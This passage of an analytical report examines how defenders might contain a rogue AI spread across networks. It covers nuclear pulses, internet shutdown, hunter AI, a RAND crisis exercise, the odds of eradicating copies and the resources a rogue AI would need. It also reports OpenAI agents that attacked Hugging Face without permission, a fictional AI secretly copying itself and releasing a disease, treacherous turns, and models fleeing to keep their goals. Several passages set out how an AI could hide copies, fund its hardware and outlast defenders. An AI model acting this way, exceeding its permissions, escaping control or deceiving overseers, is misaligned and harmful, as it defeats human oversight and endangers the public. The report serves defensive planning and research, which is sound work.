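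That description fits Trajectory Labs well, since Epoch AI noticed the attack while it was happening and the people running the test did not. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both times. They did not permanently stop the test or the model, although stopping either on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Better decisions by people could therefore have prevented this incident without any advance in containment. Cotra is concerned about later agents, which might do as much damage before the first alert.

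## Proposed responses to an AI system spread across the world's networks

OpenAI ended the incidents of July 2026 by stopping a model on computers the company controlled. It could not have done so if copies of the model had been running on thousands of other people's computers without their knowledge. Nobody has found an AI system spread this way, so the published work on fighting one consists of thought experiments and crisis exercises.

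In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three emergency measures: high-altitude nuclear explosions, an internet shutdown, and specialised AI programs that attack the rogue AI. He chose measures that might reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. He imagines an AI that is spreading worldwide, threatens an imminent catastrophe and can survive without human maintainers. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, although he thinks both would probably be critical parts of a real response.

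### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, whose first and fastest part induces a voltage in any conductor. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components attached to it. Beyond a certain size, a bigger warhead does not make the pulse much stronger. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, so the same antenna inside would pick up about 50 volts. Large data centres, the most likely targets, may have similar protection, and the only way to find out how well they would withstand a pulse is to set one off.

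One explosion can reach more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them, an area the size of Iceland, would receive at least three-quarters of the maximum field. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The attackers would have to space the explosions out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

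The pulse would hit hospitals and telephone networks as well as the AI, and its slower final part could wreck power lines. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that using the pulse would make sense only if it did enough damage to the AI's hardware, enough suitable weapons were available, no other country struck back, and the pulse hurt the AI more than the people fighting it. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover while its opponents were still without electricity. If defenders knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would do less harm.

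### Shutting down the internet

The internet is made up of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, which constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A few very large providers connect the rest. If all of these providers withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the withdrawal. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

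The domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, is an easier target. Its top level consists of 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, once copies of their records stored elsewhere had expired. People would then struggle to find websites, but an AI could keep its own list of numerical addresses. In 2009, Conficker's operators got round the blocking of domain names by letting infected machines contact each other directly.

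Engineers could also disconnect the hardware. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and nearly all traffic between continents travels through undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. The rest could still travel over satellites and large companies' private links.

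The effect of slower connections on an AI would depend on what it is sending. A one-terabyte model would need about 13 minutes to copy itself over a link of 10 gigabits per second, and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. But an instruction to an existing copy might be only a few kilobytes, and would arrive almost at once on either link. A partial shutdown might therefore greatly slow the AI's spread but do little to stop its existing copies from working together.

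None of these methods would remove the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the work without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety and the systems that run power and water supplies. Vermeer considers an attack on domain names the most practical method, but doubts it would stop a clever AI.

### Sending AI after AI

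Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised AI that defenders might release. One, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is *digital vermin*, programs that would break into computers, copy themselves and use up the processing time that the rogue AI needs. They would also take processing time from the computers' owners. The vermin would evolve as they spread, so defenders would rely partly on blind adaptation. Ideally, the vermin would have an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it against them. Without one, the vermin might remain after the rogue AI was gone.

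*Hunter/killer AI* would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need enough independence to beat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control, and Vermeer is unsure whether both are possible at once. It would have a hardware advantage because it could run in dedicated data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take processing time from other people's machines.

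Vermeer thinks specialised hunter AI is the most likely of the three measures to work, but he calls it highly speculative. He suggests using the hunters first, then an internet shutdown to limit any further spread, and the pulse as a last resort. These measures could interfere with each other. A shutdown would cut off the hunters along with the AI they were hunting, and a pulse could destroy the data centres that gave the hunters their advantage.

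### The harm done by the response

The severity of an event includes the damage that defenders do while trying to stop it. If the AI would do further harm H when left alone, and a countermeasure does damage C and has a chance p of ending the event, the countermeasure lowers the average total only if

p × H > C

Suppose the AI system will do 100 units of harm (H) unless it is stopped, and a month without the internet does 30 units of harm. The shutdown is worth trying if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, it lowers the average total harm from 100 units to 80 but raises the worst case to 130, because a failed shutdown adds its own harm to the system's.

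A shutdown is also harder to use twice against an adversary that learns, because the AI would learn from a failed attempt which connections survived. If a second attempt had only a 20 per cent chance of success, it would do 30 units of damage to prevent an average of 20. Against a worm with fixed code, the second attempt should be at least as likely to work as the first, since only the defenders would have learned anything. An AI that expected a shutdown might even provoke one with a noisy attack, in order to cut its opponents off from each other.

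### A crisis exercise with an unknown attacker

Governments might have to decide whether to accept such damage before they know what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

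In the first of two turns, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The participants do not know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

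In the first turn, the participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would call for an assertive response and preparations for a Chinese move on Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

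The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but doubted that the government knew which ones to target or had the means to do it. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, because an attacker in control of the software could ignore an electronic command.

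By the second turn, all the groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a private channel to China, set up before any crisis. In the two groups that discussed what to tell the public, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that this could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

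A delay in identifying the attacker matters more when the harm grows quickly. Harm that doubles every ten days grows by about 60 per cent in the week between the scenario's two turns, while harm that doubles every day grows 128-fold. Participants in the scenario learned who the attacker was after a week, but a real AI could prolong the doubt by planting false clues. Even without such clues, Hugging Face's defenders did not know in July 2026 whose agents had broken in.

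The exercise is better evidence about governments than about AI. Many participants said an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but they were reacting to a scenario in which the AI had already spread almost everywhere. Smith and colleagues deliberately emphasised the loss of control because they thought the possible harm was large enough to justify planning for it. The finding that the responses were incompatible is more robust, since China, terrorists and a rogue AI would call for different policies however capable the AI was.

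### Why repairs might not hold

Suppose the defenders survive the attack and begin to clean 10,000 infected computers. The chance that they find every copy is q^10,000, where q is the chance of finding any particular one:

| Chance of finding each copy | Average number missed | Chance that none is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 90% |

Scattered copies protect the AI as scattered refuges protect people in a pandemic, because the AI disappears only if every copy is lost. If one copy survived and the number doubled every week, there would be 10,000 again in about three months. The calculation treats each search as independent, which may underestimate the defenders' chances. If every copy hides in the same way, a method that finds one should find them all. An adaptive AI, however, would have a reason to hide its copies in different ways.

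Defenders would also find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a copy has survived. If a surviving copy would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing itself each week, 20 weeks without any sign of one should lower their estimate to 11 per cent. If the copy is deliberately hiding and has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing itself each week, the same 20 weeks should lower the estimate only to 45 per cent. The absence of smallpox cases was better evidence of eradication because a virus cannot hide on purpose.

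Replacing infected equipment would not be enough if the AI could get into the new equipment. Autonomous agents can use several connected services at once, so isolating one computer may not contain them, according to *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, ExecutiveGov's summary of a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The AI could also attack the tools needed for repairs. Participants in one of RAND's groups thought the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so officials could not trust their usual means of communication. All four groups wanted backup systems for infrastructure that might be too badly compromised to recover easily. These backups would have to stay disconnected until they were needed, or the AI could tamper with them, as the intruder did in the hospital example. The AI could also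 keep attacking systems after they were repaired, as the bombers did at Leuna.

### What the AI would need to keep going

A distributed AI would still depend on physical resources such as chips and electricity. Suppose it needed 10,000 advanced chips, each renting for $2 an hour and using 1.2 kilowatts including cooling. The chips would cost about $175 million a year to rent and would use 12 megawatts, as much as roughly 10,000 American homes.

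A power draw of 12 megawatts would be easy to notice in one place, but spread over 1,000 sites it would be only 12 kilowatts per site. The AI would, however, depend on 1,000 owners or landlords not looking closely, and the links between sites would be far slower than those inside a data centre. Stolen processing time also slows the owner's work or adds to their bill, and cloud companies keep records of who rents their machines.

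The AI would have to earn or steal money to rent computers. Fraud leaves victims and payment records, and banks ask for proof of identity. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered an AI that pays for its chips through email scams and hides them in scattered clusters. They found no decisive barrier to an AI doing this on a large scale, though their analysis was theoretical and no AI had attempted it.

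The AI would also need people, at least until robots could do all the maintenance. It could hire workers who did not know who employed them, or find people who wanted to help it, but any of them might talk to the police. If defenders could identify a supplier or payment route that many copies shared, they would not have to find every copy.

The AI's needs differ in how soon cutting them off would affect it. A power cut could stop a machine within minutes, or within days if it had a generator. Cutting off the supply of new chips would take much longer, since if 5 per cent of the AI's chips failed each year, about half would still be working after 13 years. Cutting off resources could also stop an AI from acting without getting rid of it, because a copy stored on a disk needs no power, money or helpers until somebody starts it.

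METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

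METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Outsiders cannot check some gaps in its evidence. The companies could withhold information or withdraw silently at any time, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Still, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July fit the assessment fairly well. They worked without permission for days, but they did so on OpenAI's hardware and stopped when their runs ended.

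An AI might try to escape before it was ready. In the scenario of *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a model flees rather than risk designing a successor that does not share its goals. An AI that fled for this reason could be much weaker than the one Vermeer imagines, and it would still have to find hardware and money while people were looking for it.

The US government's first guidance on such incidents focuses on the stage before an AI has spread. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently. The agencies also advise developers to confirm that an incident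 is contained before letting agents resume work, which might have prevented the return of OpenAI's agents on 8 July.

### Who would adapt faster?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that people would lose a contest with a superintelligent AI. They compare the contest to a chess game against a modern program, which an onlooker can be confident the program will win. They also think people would have no chance to learn from failure, because methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone.

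Their fictional example, an AI called Sable, gets people to provide its upkeep. Sable secretly copies itself to hardware its makers do not control and later releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. People then devote more computing power to AI in the search for treatments and use robots to replace lost workers, which gives Sable what it needs. The story shows how dependence on people could fail to limit an AI, but it assumes that a long series of deceptions succeeds.

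In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread through the economy, and argue that capability alone does not give an AI power over the world. People decide what to connect it to, and can limit its access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient, so that no single failure leads to disaster.

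The disagreement is partly about how large the gap between attacker and defender would be. If the AI is only somewhat better than the defenders' tools, their control of data centres, power and money could decide the outcome, but those assets may not help if it can invent attacks that defenders do not recognise. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses the *strategy-stealing assumption*, an idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that if people learn to build AI systems that share their goals, those systems could fight for control as hard as a rogue one and copy whatever strategy it used.

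Defenders might lose to a rogue AI acting at superhuman speed if they limited their own AI systems to following simple orders. The more freedom they gave those systems, the more they would depend on having built them correctly, as with hunter/killer AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that a defence that worked against a hostile superintelligence would be very valuable because it would also stop people from using one to seize power.

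The two sides also disagree about whether people will get to practise on weaker systems first. Events so far favour Narayanan and Kapoor, since the agents of 2026 caused alarming incidents while they were still weak enough for people to stop. But their argument also requires institutions to act on such warnings, and OpenAI let its test run for another week after the first alert in June. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about a much more capable system, even if every earlier one is manageable.

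### Bargaining with an AI

If people could not be sure of winning, they might do better to offer the AI a deal. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), compare the position of humans and a powerful AI with different goals to a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side would do better if both kept the peace, but each also does better by attacking, whatever the other does. With invented payoffs, it looks like this:

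| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | Humans 3, AI 3 | Humans 0, AI 4 |
| Humans attack | Humans 4, AI 0 | Humans 1, AI 1 |

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, each giving both sides a reason to preserve the relationship. A promise to leave the AI alone would be less convincing, because people would have little to lose by breaking it.

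In the example, suppose that an attack by either side ends cooperation for good. By attacking, the AI gains one extra point now but loses two points in every later round. Peace is worth keeping if the chance of another round is at least one in three. If the AI grows stronger, so that open conflict gives it 2.5 points instead of 1, the chance must be at least two in three. Once conflict gives it more than 3 points, no amount of future trade makes peace worth keeping. An AI that could win outright with one attack would not have to worry about later rounds.

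The main weakness of the proposal to trade with the AI and grant it rights is that trade protects people only while the AI gains more from trading than it could by taking what they have. An AI that needs human workers to run its power supply has a reason to deal with them, but it may lose that reason when robots can replace them. It might also agree to a bargain only to buy time until it is strong enough to break the agreement, which is called a treacherous turn. The AI could not fully rely on human promises either, because a later government could cancel its rights.

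Bargaining with a distributed AI would be harder still. Participants in RAND's exercise wanted to understand the agents' motives so that they could communicate with them, but the agents never replied. Even if one copy agreed to stop, it might be unable to commit the others, and people could not easily check whether every copy had complied. Legal rights to own property and make contracts would make it easier for an AI to pay for chips, but would also make its purchases easier to see.

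An offer to give an AI's goals some weight would probably be more useful before the AI escaped. A model that flees because it does not trust its successor is choosing between a dangerous escape and the loss of its goals. It would have less reason to escape if it believed that people would keep their promise, and the developer could still check that it was running only where it should be.
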